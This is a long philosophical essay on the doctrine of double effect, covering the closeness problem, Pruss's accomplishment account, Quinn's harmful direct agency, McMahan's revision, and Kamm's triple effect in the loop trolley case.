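Ralph Wedgwood, in a 2011 paper, leaves the boundary of intention unchanged. He asks whether the state of affairs the agent intends is bad, even if it is not the worst thing that happens. His version of double effect does not absolutely ban intending a bad state of affairs, but it requires more justification for intending one than for foreseeing one.

As Chyrowicz sets out his account, a state of affairs is bad if it meets two conditions:

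1. A person of good character, who knows the true moral generalisations about how such things usually turn out, would have expectations about this state that made her regard news of it as bad news.
2. In the case at hand those expectations come true, and things do turn out badly in the way that this state would lead her to expect.

In Wedgwood's footbridge case, the man wears a heavy backpack, and his body and the pack together stop the trolley. The bystander intends the trolley to hit him. Any decent person would think it bad news that a trolley had hit a man, and the man does in fact die, so the bystander intends something bad even without intending the death. In the cave, the explorers intend to blow a man's body apart, which is also bad news. News that a trolley has moved onto a side track is not bad, other things being equal. The second condition, that the outcome is in fact bad, presumably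 helps the ordinary surgeon, because news that someone has cut a patient open sounds bad, but the patient gets better.

This proposal handles the footbridge case better than the others, because it does not have to show that the bystander intends a death or even an injury. The difficulty lies in the phrase "other things being equal". Nelkin and Rickless, among others, object that the answer depends on how the news is worded. A good person who hears that a trolley has moved onto a side track where a workman is trapped will think that very bad news. The same is true of the hysterectomy if the news mentions the fetus, and of the tactical raid if it mentions the families next door.

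Wedgwood's defender can answer that we are not free to choose the message, because it has to report what the agent intends. The bystander at the switch does not intend that there be a workman on the track. This seems right, but it depends on the strict reading to keep the workman out of the message, and the explorers can use the strict reading too. They can say that they intend only for the opening to be clear, which is good news. For the message to include the blowing apart of a body, we have to insist that it report how they clear the opening. The method does seem to be part of their plan, though an explorer could still try to describe it as an explosion in the opening, without mentioning the man.

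### The first mammal in the zoo

All these criteria connect one state of affairs with another. They do not help with Pruss's zoo, where Sam shoots the first mammal he sees, which is the zookeeper, because the mammal's death and the zookeeper's death are the same death. News that a mammal has died in a zoo is not very bad either. Pruss concludes that the problem is the verb "intend". Suppose Marcus kills the writer Cicero to reduce competition for another writer, Tully, without realising that Cicero is Tully. He intends to kill Cicero but not Tully, because what people intend depends on how they think of it.

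In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss moves from what an agent intends to what he accomplishes. An agent's plan consists of his ends and whatever he means to bring about for their sake. He accomplishes whatever in the world fulfils the plan or part of it, however he thinks of it. Marcus planned the death of Cicero, who is also called Tully, so he accomplished the death of Tully. Cicero's body also fed some worms, but Marcus did not accomplish that, since his plan would have succeeded to the same degree if the worms had not eaten the body.

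Pruss then restates double effect to say that an action is intrinsically wrong on account of resulting in a basic evil if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil. A basic evil is something bad in itself, such as a death. Sam accomplished the death of a mammal, which was the death of a human being, so he acted wrongly even if he never thought of her as human. Someone who shoots and misses accomplishes no death, so Pruss adds that it is also wrong to try to do wrong.

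The principle also covers a chief executive who tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract. The subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. The executive did not intend the bombing, because it was not in her plan, but it fulfilled her plan, and so she accomplished it. Pruss says this holds even if she knew the subordinate would use a bomb, since that fact may have mattered as little to her as the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem.

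Pruss's account depends on deciding when two things are identical, and Bennett had argued that no answer would suit double effect. If every description picks out a separate event, the terror bomber can claim that he brought about only "deaths as a means to ending the war". If one event can have many descriptions, the explosion at the factory may be the same event as the killing of the civilians next door, which would make the tactical bomber as guilty as the terror bomber. Pruss accepts that one event can have many descriptions but denies that this makes the two bombers equally guilty. He argues that the explosion is identical with the cause of the deaths, but a cause is never identical with its effect, so the tactical bomber has not accomplished the deaths. Nor is a cause of death always a basic evil, since people can die from drinking a cup of water.

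By the same reasoning, a bystander who pushes the heavy man does not accomplish his death. The bystander accomplishes the absorption of the trolley's kinetic energy by the man's body, which causes the death and is therefore distinct from it. Pruss accepts this and condemns the push on another ground. Absorbing that much energy gravely endangers the man's life, and it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. A soldier may throw himself on a grenade because he chooses the danger himself. At the switch, the bystander accomplishes only the trolley's taking a particular path, which is dangerous only because someone happens to be on it.

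The explorers are probably harder to excuse under Pruss's principle than the bystander on the bridge. Pruss says that some causes of death, such as decapitation, are themselves basic evils, and blowing a man apart seems to be another. But the fortress bombers need detonations over the towns, which are dangerous only because people live there, and the people's presence does not affect what appears on the screens. If that excuses the bystander at the switch, it seems to excuse the bombers as well.

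Pruss also acknowledges that his version ties ethics to metaphysics. Some philosophers think that a person is distinct from the human animal that shares her body. If they are right, someone might accomplish the animal's death without accomplishing the person's. Pruss replies that such a killer is clearly a murderer, and takes this as an argument against the metaphysics. This resembles backsolving, except that he adjusts a theory of persons, rather than the notion of intention, to fit the verdict. He does not settle how finely to divide accomplishments, and says only that they cannot be as fine-grained as propositions, because double effect would then justify almost everything.

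On one defence of the older wording, double effect does not excuse Sam once we describe his intention using the distinction between closed-ended and open-ended means. An open-ended means is one that the agent specifies only loosely, such as "the first mammal I see" or "whatever it takes", leaving circumstances to determine what fits. If Sam adopts such a means and can see that a zookeeper fits it, it is natural to say that he intends to kill her. Pruss would deny this, since he thinks that knowledge changes what people intend only if it helps explain what they do. The distinction also seems unlikely to help elsewhere. The explorers, for example, leave nothing open. They know whose body is in the way and what dynamite will do to it, and they still say that they do not intend his death.

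### Why no criterion has won

Nelkin and Rickless think the proposals share a deeper fault, the idea that certain acts are wrong because the agent aims at something evil. If "evil" means wrong, the explanation is circular. If it means bad for somebody, aiming at evil is not always wrong. They prefer a version of double effect closer to Warren Quinn's, which does not depend on whether the agent intends the harm. The second objection is less damaging to views like Wedgwood's, on which intended harm only needs a stronger justification. He can agree that aiming at something bad is sometimes permissible, but he still has to explain why it needs more justification than foreseeing it.

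Chyrowicz thinks the cases are part of the trouble, because they differ too much in structure for a single principle to cover them all. Philosophers also tend to present them in pairs, so the hysterectomy looks harmless next to the craniotomy, and the tactical raid looks harmless next to the terror raid. The hysterectomy and the tactical raid are much harder to excuse when considered on their own. She suggests treating at least some cases individually, as Aquinas did with killing in self-defence. He judged the defender's intention by how much force he used rather than by what he said about it, and took more force than necessary to show that he was out to kill.

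Aquinas's test works because other people can observe excess force. It doesn't help in the cave, where the explorers might use only as much dynamite as they need. Judging each case separately also makes backsolving easier. A program that checks plans has to handle cases its programmers never considered, so it can't rely on someone judging each one.

| Criterion | Case it handles | Case it fails |
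|---|---|---|
| Logical entailment | Crushing a skull and changing its shape | The cave |
| Causal inevitability or near certainty | The cave | The switch, if the workman cannot escape |
| Inconceivability (Bennett) | The cave | The weapons store under an inhabited building |
| Constitution (FitzPatrick) | The cave | The footbridge, if the man dies later |
| Role in the agent's planning (Bratman) | The two bombers | The cave |
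| Likely further reasons to kill (Hills) | The cave | The footbridge |
| Felt closeness (Delaney) | The cave and the fortress | Any case where people's feelings differ |
| Intending a bad state of affairs (Wedgwood) | The footbridge | The switch, if the description mentions the workman |
| Accomplishment (Pruss) | The first mammal | The fortress, and the footbridge without the added rule about danger |
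| Open-ended means | The first mammal | The cave |

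## Quinn's harmful direct agency

Every criterion of closeness is meant to link the harm to something the agent admits to intending. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) abandoned this approach. He granted Hart and Bennett that neither the surgeon in a craniotomy nor the terror bomber has to intend a death. But the surgeon plainly intends to do something to the child, and the bomber to the civilians. Quinn's version of double effect depends on whether the agent intends to involve the victim in his plan, and does not require that he intend the harm.

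### The definition

On Quinn's definition, harmful agency is direct when four things are true:

1. Someone suffers harm.
2. The agent deliberately involves that person in something.
3. He does so to further his purpose by way of that very involvement.
4. The harm comes, at least in part, from the involvement.

Harmful agency is indirect if the agent does not intend to further his purpose by involving the victim, or if the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. Quinn holds that, other things being equal, harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. On his view, enough good can justify harmful direct agency too.

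Nothing in the list requires the harm to be useful, or the useful part of the plan to be connected with the harm in what Quinn calls "some especially close way." He can therefore leave aside whether the terror bomber kills intentionally.

As it stands, the definition covers too much. Fischer and colleagues mention a commander in a justified war who orders his troops into a battle in which some of them die. McMahan mentions an official who summons a juror, which restricts her liberty. Quinn answers that direct agency counts against an act only if the act already infringes one of the victim's rights, such as the right to life or to bodily integrity, and that it then makes the infringement harder to justify. Ordinarily the order and the summons don't violate any right of the soldiers or the juror.

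### The definition at work

In the footbridge case, the bystander puts the heavy man on the track because the man's body will stop the trolley, and the collision that stops it also kills him. The agency is direct even if the bystander only wanted to move the man, since Quinn's definition covers moving him onto the track for the sake of the rescue. It is also direct even though a man made of iron would have stopped the trolley without being harmed.

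The bystander at the switch wants the trolley off the main track and has no purpose that involves the workman. His agency is indirect, although the workman's death is just as certain. Quinn also used three pairs of cases, which Fischer and colleagues set out. Two are the bombers and the operations on pregnant women. In the third, doctors lack the resources to fully investigate and treat a life-threatening disease, and they leave the hardest cases untreated for a different reason in each version.

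| Case | What the agent intends for the people harmed | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy | That the child's skull be narrow enough to pass, by crushing it | Direct |
| Hysterectomy | Nothing, since the plan concerns the uterus | Indirect |
| Terror bombing | That bombs strike them, so that the enemy loses heart | Direct |
| Tactical bombing | Nothing, since the plan concerns the military target | Indirect |
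| Leaving patients untreated to study the disease | That they stay ill under observation | Direct |
| Leaving patients untreated to cure the easier cases | Nothing, since the plan concerns the other patients | Indirect |

The medical pair shows that direct agency can consist in letting harm happen.

Simon Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, turns the definition into a counterfactual question about whether the agent, given the constraints of the situation, had to involve the person harmed in order to reach the goal. (He is not the William FitzPatrick who proposed the constitution criterion.) Nothing would stop the trolley without the heavy man, but the bystander at the switch would save the same five people by exactly the same means if the workman weren't there. In the craniotomy, Fitzpatrick says, the surgeon can save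 the mother only by crushing the skull, so the surgeon has to involve the fetus.

But Quinn applies a different test to each case. To clear the bystander at the switch of direct agency, he imagines that the workman is not there. If we imagine that the fetus is not there, the woman is in no danger and needs no surgery. The craniotomy counts as direct agency only if we keep the fetus in the case and ask whether the surgeon could have left it alone. Anyone who wants to mechanise the definition, including the AI researchers whose software removes the victim and checks whether the plan still works, has to choose between these tests.

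### Using people and removing them

Quinn calls direct agency opportunistic when the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and eliminative when the agent removes a victim who is in the way. A simple check is whether the agent would have been better off if the victim had never been there. The bystander on the bridge would have been worse off, because he would have had no way to stop the trolley, so his agency is opportunistic. The terror bomber and the doctors who study untreated patients also need their victims. The explorers in the cave could have walked out, so their agency is eliminative, as is that of the surgeon in the craniotomy and of someone who kills an attacker in self-defence.

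The difference matters for Quinn's "vaguely Kantian" explanation of what is wrong with direct agency. Some people can serve a goal only by losing something their rights protect. Quinn thinks they should, as a rule, serve that goal only voluntarily. A direct agent presumes that his victims are available to him and treats them "as if they were then and there for his purposes". The tactical bomber may care far too little about the families next to the factory, but he does not presume that they are available to him.

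*Wild Goose Chase* (Steinhoff 2018) quotes a passage in which Quinn imagines that the civilians have effective bomb shelters. The terror bomber could then succeed only if they cooperated by staying outside, while the tactical bomber would see no point in their doing so. Steinhoff replies that if the civilians had anti-aircraft guns, the tactical bomber would also need their cooperation, in the form of not firing. This seems to miss the difference Quinn has in mind, because both pilots need people not to shoot them down, but only the terror bomber also needs people under the bombs.

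The explanation fits opportunistic agency better than eliminative agency. A surgeon who would much prefer the fetus not to be stuck there hardly presumes that it exists for her purposes. Quinn also says that the direct agent sees his victims as "material to be strategically shaped or framed". That description fits a craniotomy closely, but Fischer and colleagues find it unclear what it adds. If Quinn gave up on eliminative cases, his account would no longer cover the cave case, the example that first raised the problem of closeness.

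### Does a direct agent need a bad attitude?

Steinhoff thinks Quinn is wrong about the agent's attitude. Suppose a villain on the telephone will kill ten children unless the agent immediately slaps the innocent man beside him. Slapping the man is direct agency, yet the agent may think throughout that the man has a right not to be slapped and that only the children's lives override it, and he may apologise afterwards. Now suppose the villain demands only a slapping movement, and the man's face happens to be in its path. The agency is now indirect, but the agent can have exactly the same respect for the man and the same regret.

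Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that regarding someone as available for use can also lie behind permissible acts. A surgeon would happily cut up one patient for organs to save five others, but he holds back because a senior colleague believes in double effect and he wants a promotion. Later, angry with himself for having let the five die, he turns a runaway trolley from five people towards one. He would not have spared the patient or turned the trolley for these reasons if he had not regarded the patient as available for use. But most people would say that both acts were permissible. Reibetanz concludes that the attitude may reveal something about his character without making his acts wrong.

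Reibetanz also mentions a way to avoid the problem, which is to read Quinn as objecting to how the agent treats people, whatever the agent thinks of them. On this reading, the wrong is involving people in one's purposes without giving them the chance to consent. She rejects it because it would also make it wrong to benefit someone as a means without asking. That objection seems answerable, since Quinn's principle applies only where the involvement deprives a person of something that rights protect, and benefiting someone usually doesn't.

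Fischer and colleagues have a better objection to the reading. The families next to the factory did not consent to die either, so if the terror bomber acts wrongly because his victims did not consent, then so does the tactical bomber. Quinn can reply that his principle concerns consent to serve a purpose, and that the families serve none. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that serving someone against one's will is worse than merely suffering for his sake against one's will, which skeptics of double effect doubt. Fischer and colleagues concede that they have only shifted the burden of argument to the Kantian, which seems right.

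### Jack, Sam and the drunk drivers

Even if harmful direct agency is worse, Quinn's definition may pick out the wrong acts. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and would feel awkward with Sam there. He gets Sam to leave by making up a story about music at the coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the drive over. Jack has violated Sam's right not to be deceived. He has involved Sam in something because it served his purpose, and Sam died as a result. By Quinn's definition this is harmful direct agency, although Jack only wanted Sam to leave the library.

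Quinn could reply that Jack had no idea Sam would die, since he limits the doctrine to harms that the agent foresees. Fischer and colleagues therefore change the story. Jack now knows that drunk drivers are holding a drag race in the area and that one of them will hit Sam, but he sends Sam anyway, without warning him. Nobody would call this permissible, but Fischer and colleagues say that Jack's motives have the same structure as the tactical bomber's, since he foresees a death that does not serve his purpose. Quinn's definition nevertheless groups Jack with the terror bomber.

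Quinn might tighten his definition by requiring that the harm come from precisely the aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, but Sam died because he was on the road to the coffeehouse, and any other destination would have served Jack as well. On this narrower reading, Jack's agency is indirect. But the terror bomber needed only the appearance of death, and his victims died because he produced it with real explosions, when Hollywood special effects would have served him as well. By the same reasoning his agency is arguably indirect too, although Quinn designed the definition to count it as direct.

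The looser reading therefore condemns Jack for the wrong reason, and the narrower one fails to condemn the terror bomber. Dropping bombs on people was the bomber's means to the appearance, and it caused the harm, but this doesn't save the narrower reading, because sending Sam for a drive was likewise Jack's means to an empty library. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still has to say how closely involvement and harm must be connected, which is the problem he set out to avoid.

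Quinn's best course may be to keep the looser reading and accept the result about Jack. The explorers in the cave want only to get somebody out of the way, and they choose a method that they know will kill him, as Jack does with Sam. Both cases are eliminative agency, so anyone who wants to condemn the explorers on Quinn's grounds has a reason to condemn Jack on the same grounds. The cases differ in that dynamite kills at once, while the drive takes some minutes and requires a drunk driver to come along. If that makes Jack's case feel different, the feeling is about closeness, which Quinn's account does not need.

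### The bomber who hits the wrong building

In another case from Fischer and colleagues, a terror bomber aims at a school, misses, and hits a hospital. The victims died from something he did not intend for them, and the bombing he did intend never happened, so it contributed nothing. Read literally, Quinn's definition makes the bomber's agency indirect, so the raid should be easier to justify than if he had hit the school.

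They make the point again with a bomb hidden in a black box in a library, next to some extremely valuable books. In one version, the agents send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box, and the bomb kills her once she has carried it clear of the books. In another, they give her a steel case and tell her to put the books in it, expecting the bomb to kill her while she works. She forgets her instructions and carries off the black box instead, with the same result. The agents treated her the same way both times, but in the second version what they intended did not happen, so her mistake seems to improve their conduct.

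The natural answer is to judge the plan rather than the outcome. Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's own definition refers to what actually contributes to the harm, and that people use double effect to assess acts afterwards as well as in advance. This is a good objection to Quinn's wording, but a defender can change the wording, as McMahan has done.

Another version of the library story is harder to answer. Mary is working far from the books, and the agents carry the bomb across the room, put it on her table and run. Her presence does nothing for them, so their agency is indirect, yet this seems no easier to justify than tricking her into carrying the bomb. The stakes may hide a difference. Quinn's principle only raises the amount of good needed to justify an act, and no collection of books is worth nearly enough to justify either act. If the bomb threatened five people instead of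 the books, moving it next to Mary would look much like turning the trolley at the switch, and many who would allow that would still refuse to trick her into carrying the bomb.

### McMahan's revision

McMahan calls his paper a friendly revision, and he objects to the condition about rights in Quinn's definition. Suppose a nephew asks his wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and roll up the car windows. The chance of lightning is one in a million, but it strikes and kills the uncle. The condition keeps the definition from condemning this request, because asking a favour violates no right. Now suppose the nephew stands to inherit, and sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike. He makes the same request and creates the same risk, so if the innocent request violated no right, neither does this one. Quinn's definition therefore doesn't condemn it either, although the nephew's intention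 seems to make all the difference.

In McMahan's other example, a passer-by allows a death. She finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless he gets first aid in the next five minutes. Giving it would expose her to a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a fatal infection, which does not deter her. Then she sees his organ donor card, remembers two friends who need transplants, and goes to call an ambulance instead, so that he will live just long enough for his organs to be used. McMahan thinks that if she had held back because of the infection, she would have violated no right. It follows that Quinn cannot object to her actual reason either, since on his view direct agency only strengthens a right that already exists. Granting every innocent person in need a right to aid would avoid this problem, but then having a right would amount to no more than having an interest, and Quinn's view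 requires rights to be more than interests.

McMahan therefore drops the condition about rights. In his version, an act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent intends to affect or involve a person in his plans and strictly intends an effect on that person of one of these kinds:

1. The effect is itself bad for the person.
2. The agent believes that the effect is bad for the person under some other description.
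3. The agent believes that, in the circumstances, the effect is enough to cause the person significant harm, or to make such harm highly probable.

This definition settles most of the troublesome cases. The terror bomber intends bombs to land on people and believes this will kill or injure them. The pilot who hits the hospital intended his bombs to land on the people in the school, and the definition depends on what he intended, so it still applies to him although he missed. The greedy nephew intends to expose his uncle to a risk, which McMahan counts as bad in itself. The innocent nephew intends only that his uncle roll up the windows, and he does not believe this makes harm likely.

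The third clause looks like the criterion of near-certainty, which failed on the switch case. McMahan can use it because he applies it only to harm that follows from an effect the agent intends on the victim, and the bystander at the switch intends no effect on the workman. He says that intending an effect one believes will kill is morally tantamount to intending to kill, without claiming that the bomber intends the deaths. This is still a closure rule, but it is no longer meant to describe the agent's mind.

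Summoning a juror counts as direct agency again, because McMahan has given up the condition that excluded it. He therefore adds "nullifiers", facts that cancel the usual significance of intention. These include the juror's duty to serve, the victim's consent, and the victim's guilt, which is why someone may use a flame-thrower against a murderous attacker. Followers of Aquinas would reject that last explanation, since they think a private person may never intend to kill, even in self-defence. McMahan's list is also open-ended. Whenever his definition counts an innocent-seeming act as direct agency, a defender can look for another nullifier, and unless that nullifier has some independent support, the defender is just choosing it to get the desired verdict.

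### The soldier on the grenade

Heroic self-sacrifice shows how much Quinn's account depends on the nullifiers. On the traditional view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his own death. On Quinn's definition, he involves himself in the explosion because his body will absorb it, which is direct agency. Shelly Kagan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would surely say that person intended the harm as a means, so we should say the same of the soldier who jumps.

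Quinn can easily show that the soldier may jump, since his principle is that people should serve a goal only voluntarily, and the soldier volunteers. But the encyclopedia's point is about why he may jump. Defenders of double effect used to cite the case as a success for the doctrine because the soldier's death was a side effect. If his agency is direct, his consent explains why he may jump, and the distinction between means and side effects does not. That distinction would not explain why lethal self-defence is permissible either. Quinn's version keeps the verdicts but loses part of the evidence that made people believe in the doctrine.

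### Rearranging molecules

Pruss (2020), in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, applies the strict reading to the victim. He imagines a callous doctor who performs a craniotomy and intends only to rearrange certain molecules so that he can remove them. The molecules make up a fetus, but this plays no part in the doctor's reasoning, and he would do the same if the fetus were already dead. The explorers can likewise say that they wanted to disperse a cloud of molecules. If these agents intend no effect on a person, Quinn's definition does not apply to them.

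The argument also applies to the bridge case, where the bystander needs something heavy on the track and a heavy enough sack of sand would do. So Quinn cannot take the strict reading entirely for granted. He needs a rule that someone who intends to act on a thing they know is a person counts as intending to act on a person. Pruss thinks such rules are false, and adds that anyone who accepts them can use William FitzPatrick's criterion of constitution instead.

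The second point does not obviously follow. FitzPatrick has to connect two states of affairs, a crushed skull and a death, whereas Quinn only has to connect the molecules on the operating table with the child they belong to, and that connection is seldom in doubt. Quinn also does not have to say that the callous doctor thinks of the molecules as a child. A version of the doctrine could count what the doctor does to them as something he does to the child, much as Pruss himself held that Sam, who planned to kill a mammal, accomplished the death of the zookeeper.

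A commenter on Pruss's post suggested something like this. She wrote that an agent commits wrongful homicide if he takes it upon himself to change matter that he knows makes up an innocent person's body, in a way that he knows is lethal. Pruss replied with a case in which a stranger, acting on an innocent misunderstanding, is drawing a gun on a member of the agent's family and is so fragile that any blow will kill him. Deflecting the stranger's arm seems permissible, but her condition would make it wrongful homicide. She then excluded actions that would not normally harm a healthy person, so that one may, for instance, gently open a dying man's lips to get at a whistle. Pruss thought this might be the most promising approach, though he did not say that it solved the problem.

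### What remains of closeness

Nelkin and Rickless (2014) give the most developed defence of Quinn's approach in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, where they limit the doctrine more explicitly than Quinn did. Their principle applies only when harm must come to someone to achieve a good, no lesser harm would suffice, the agent foresees the harm, and all other things are equal. In those cases, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency.

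These limits exclude many of the counterexamples. Jack could have asked Sam to leave or warned him about the race. The people who sent Mary for the bomb could have used a robot, which Fischer and colleagues include in the story. No one had to be harmed, so the principle does not compare these acts with others. But the limits do not explain how harm and involvement must be connected, because one can rewrite the stories to satisfy them. Suppose Sam is unknowingly blocking the only way out for five people, can be reached only by telephone, and will move only if a message sends him down the road where the drivers are racing. We again have to decide whether his death comes from his involvement in the way that matters.

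Nelkin and Rickless also propose a different rationale, replacing what they call Quinn's "dependent right" with an "independent right". Quinn thought that people have a claim against being involved in someone else's direct agency only where the act already affects another of their rights. An independent right would presumably not depend on another right in this way. If so, it would give the accident victim a complaint against the passer-by who wanted his organs, which Quinn's version could not do. Without some limit, it would also seem to give the juror the same complaint.

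Quinn's definition removes the problem of closeness from the cases that made it famous. We no longer have to show that a collision with a trolley, or a crushed skull, is the same thing as a death, only that one leads to the other, which nobody disputes. But Quinn's wording requires that what the agent intends for the victim "contribute to their harm", so the same problem returns when we ask what counts as contributing. A loose reading covers Sam's drive and the uncle's trip to the car, while a narrow one misses the terror bomber. McMahan's answer is that the agent must believe the harm to be certain or highly probable. This also draws a line somewhere on a scale, but on a scale that, unlike closeness, people can measure.

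The fortress bombing remains difficult because it is unclear whether the agent involves the victims at all. Quinn had considered David Lewis's version, in which the enemy's leaders watch from afar and the bombs explode an instant before anyone in the city below feels them, so the bomber needs no physical effect on the inhabitants. Partly for this reason, Quinn chose the word "involving" over "affecting", and said that the bomber involves the civilians by making bombs explode over them. But the same explosions over an empty city would achieve the same aim, so it is hard to see how the plan works by involving the inhabitants. Fischer and colleagues imagine leaders who give in because of an optical illusion that the plane creates on its final approach, after an automatic process has made the bombing irreversible. If creating the illusion counts as involving the civilians, almost anything would.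 If it does not, this raid should be easier to justify than Lewis's, but it is surely just as bad.

Similarly, the two encodings of the robot and the piggy bank disagreed about whether the broken china was a means, but Quinn's definition gives the same result for both. In each, the robot strikes the bank to get at the coin, and the bank breaks because the robot struck it, while the robot has no plans for the baby. But neither encoding records what the robot strikes, so a programmer would have to add that. If she described the action as a sharp shock at a certain spot on the shelf, which frees the coin and breaks whatever is standing there, the robot would have no plans for the bank either.

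## The loop case and Kamm's doctrine of triple effect

Four years before Quinn published his definition, Thomson described a case that is as much a problem for that definition as for the traditional doctrine. A bystander turns a trolley, as in the switch case, but she needs the man on the side track to stop it, just as the bystander on the bridge needs the man he pushes.

### A track that curves back

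In the loop case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main track behind the five, so the trolley can reach them from either direction. The one man on the side track is heavy enough for his body to stop the trolley. If he were not there, a trolley turned onto the side track would run round the loop and kill the five anyway.

The collision with the man therefore saves the five, and Thomson thought anyone who turned the trolley would seem to intend that collision. She also thought turning the trolley was permissible. The loop case differs from the switch case only by a length of track beyond the man, which the trolley never reaches, and she could not see how that could matter. If she is right on both points, a rule against harming as a means forbids something permissible, so it cannot be what makes the push from the bridge wrong.

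*A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (Kleingeld 2020) adds a drawbridge to the far part of the loop. The man's body stops the trolley whether the bridge is up or down. Yet if the loop matters, turning the trolley is wrong when the bridge is down and may be permissible when it is up. Thomson wrote in 2016 that it would be "thoroughly odd" if the permissibility of turning the trolley depended on such a connection. A defender of double effect can consistently reply that the bridge's position determines whether saving the five requires the man's body, which is what the condition on means concerns, but the result feels no less odd.

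The consequentialist Alastair Norcross makes a similar complaint about every rule of this kind in *Off Her Trolley?* (2008). In his example, a general can divert a meteor only by throwing a grenade into a launch room. The blast will push a dead scientist's body onto the launch button and kill a second scientist, who is unconscious. The second scientist's death seems to be a side effect, like the deaths of the families next to the factory in the tactical raid. Afterwards the general learns that the launcher works only if nobody in the room shows signs of life, so the second death was necessary. Norcross thinks it absurd that the mechanics of a trigger could decide whether the general acted permissibly. But the general did not know about the mechanism when he threw the grenade, so it does not change whether his act was permissible under double effect. The drawbridge is a better example because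 the bystander can know its position in advance.

Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, reports that most moral philosophers who have given him their views think it permissible to turn the trolley in the loop case, though people who took an online test split about evenly. Norcross discusses Henry Richardson, who thinks it wrong, and Kleingeld cites Samuel Kerstein for the same view. Kahn (2021), in *Kant and the trolley*, notes that Thomson later held that the driver may turn the trolley in the original case but a bystander may not. If she was right, the loop would no longer be a counterexample to double effect, but the doctrine would also lose much of what it was supposed to explain, because a bystander would be wrong to throw the switch as well as to push the man.

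### When the five are already a shield

In *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Kaufman (2016) argues against the widespread belief that the loop decisively refutes double effect. The layout of the track offers one way to resist that belief. In Thomson's description, the five men are thin, but their bodies together would stop the trolley. Without them, it would go round the loop the other way and kill the heavy man from behind. Michael Costa argued in 1987 that this partly explains why the bystander may turn the trolley, since the five are already protecting the one.

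To remove this complication, Otsuka stipulates that the main track runs straight on past the five, so the trolley would carry on harmlessly if they weren't there. Pruss thinks this change reverses the verdict. *Two looping trolley scenarios* (Pruss 2023) compares the symmetrical loop to a tunnel too narrow for anyone to step aside, where a trolley is heading towards five small people standing in front of one large person. Pruss thinks we may move the large person to the front, because all six are in danger, the small people shield the large one only by luck, and the large one ought in justice to give up that protection. Pruss also thinks a duty to consent to being endangered has much the same moral effect as consent, so the bystander in the symmetrical loop may turn the trolley too.

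In the loop with the straight track, the heavy man was in no danger, and turning the trolley towards him is like throwing a passer-by in front of it. Pruss says it makes no difference whether we move the man or the trolley, since motion is relative.

This lets a defender of double effect accept Thomson's verdict about her own case and reject it for the other version. Pruss bases the difference on who was already in danger, not on what the agent intends. He says that in both loops she intends the man's body to absorb the trolley's energy and does not intend his death. His answer is also odd, because it makes the verdict depend on a stretch of track beyond the five, which the trolley will not reach either.

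The philosopher Frances Kamm wants to permit turning the trolley even when the track runs straight on, a version called the loop case.

### The party

In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Kamm imagines a host who wants to throw a party to have fun. She knows it will leave a big mess, and she wouldn't hold it if she had to clean up alone. But she expects her friends to feel indebted to her, an unpleasant feeling that will lead them to help. So she throws the party.

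Kamm says that the host acts *because* her friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. She holds the party for fun, and the guests' feeling only removes what would otherwise have been a good reason not to hold it. In Kamm's terms, fun is the primary reason, and the indebtedness is a secondary reason that "defeats the defeaters" of the primary one. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones. Kamm adds a third kind, effects that an agent foresees and counts on without intending them, and Thomas Hurka suggested the name "triple effect". Kamm raises several problems for the doctrine and does not endorse it without qualification.

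Kamm has a smaller example that may be more convincing. Someone carries in a tray of dessert on which a friend has put a corkscrew. She knows she will need it to open the wine, but she might refuse to make the slightest extra effort to fetch one, perhaps because she thinks it wrong to aim at getting one. She can still plan to open the wine, since the corkscrew will arrive with the dessert. If this is right, a rational person need not intend everything she knows her plan requires.

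Even the strict reading depends on the assumption that an agent intends what her plan requires. Kamm denies this, and if she is right, it would matter a great deal for the closeness problem.

Kamm also has to reject a common test for intention, which she calls the Counterfactual Test in *Failures of Just War Theory*. Suppose the harm would not occur if you acted, but everything else stayed the same. If you would then have a reason not to act, the test implies that you intend the harm. The host would have a reason to cancel the party if her friends were not going to feel indebted, so the test implies that she intends them to feel indebted. Kamm takes this to show that the test is faulty.

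Masek's slightly different test asks whether the agent would still reach her goal without the effect, and it handles the party case better. If the friends felt no debt and went home, the host would still have had her fun, though she would have to clean up alone. On this test, she does not intend their indebtedness. In the loop case, both tests give the same answer. Without the collision the five would die, so the bystander would have no reason to turn the trolley, and she would not reach her goal if she did.

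### From the party to the trolley

Kamm reaches a different answer by describing the bystander's aim more narrowly. The bystander acts because the trolley is heading for the five from the front, and turning it removes that threat. But turning it also creates a new threat, because the trolley could now reach the five from behind. The collision with the one person prevents this.

| | Party | Loop |
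|---|---|---|
| What the act is for | Fun | The trolley no longer threatens the five from the front |
| Problem the act would create | A mess | The trolley threatens the five from behind |
| Harm that takes care of it | Guests feel indebted and clean up | The trolley hits the man and stops |

On this description, the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. She does not intend the collision, so double effect no longer forbids the act if its condition on means is read as a ban on intended harm.

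Kamm supports the description with Bratman's account of intention, which tells the two bombers apart by how they plan. She argues that the bystander need not plan like someone who intends the collision:

1. The bystander does not look for ways to hit the man. She notices that what she must do to deal with the threat from the front will also, without any further effort, lead to the collision.
2. If the trolley were going to jump over the man and come round at the five, she need not be willing to give it the extra push that would make it hit him.
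3. She could turn the trolley and then consistently try to pull the man out of its way. If she failed, the five would be saved. If she succeeded, they would be no worse off than before.

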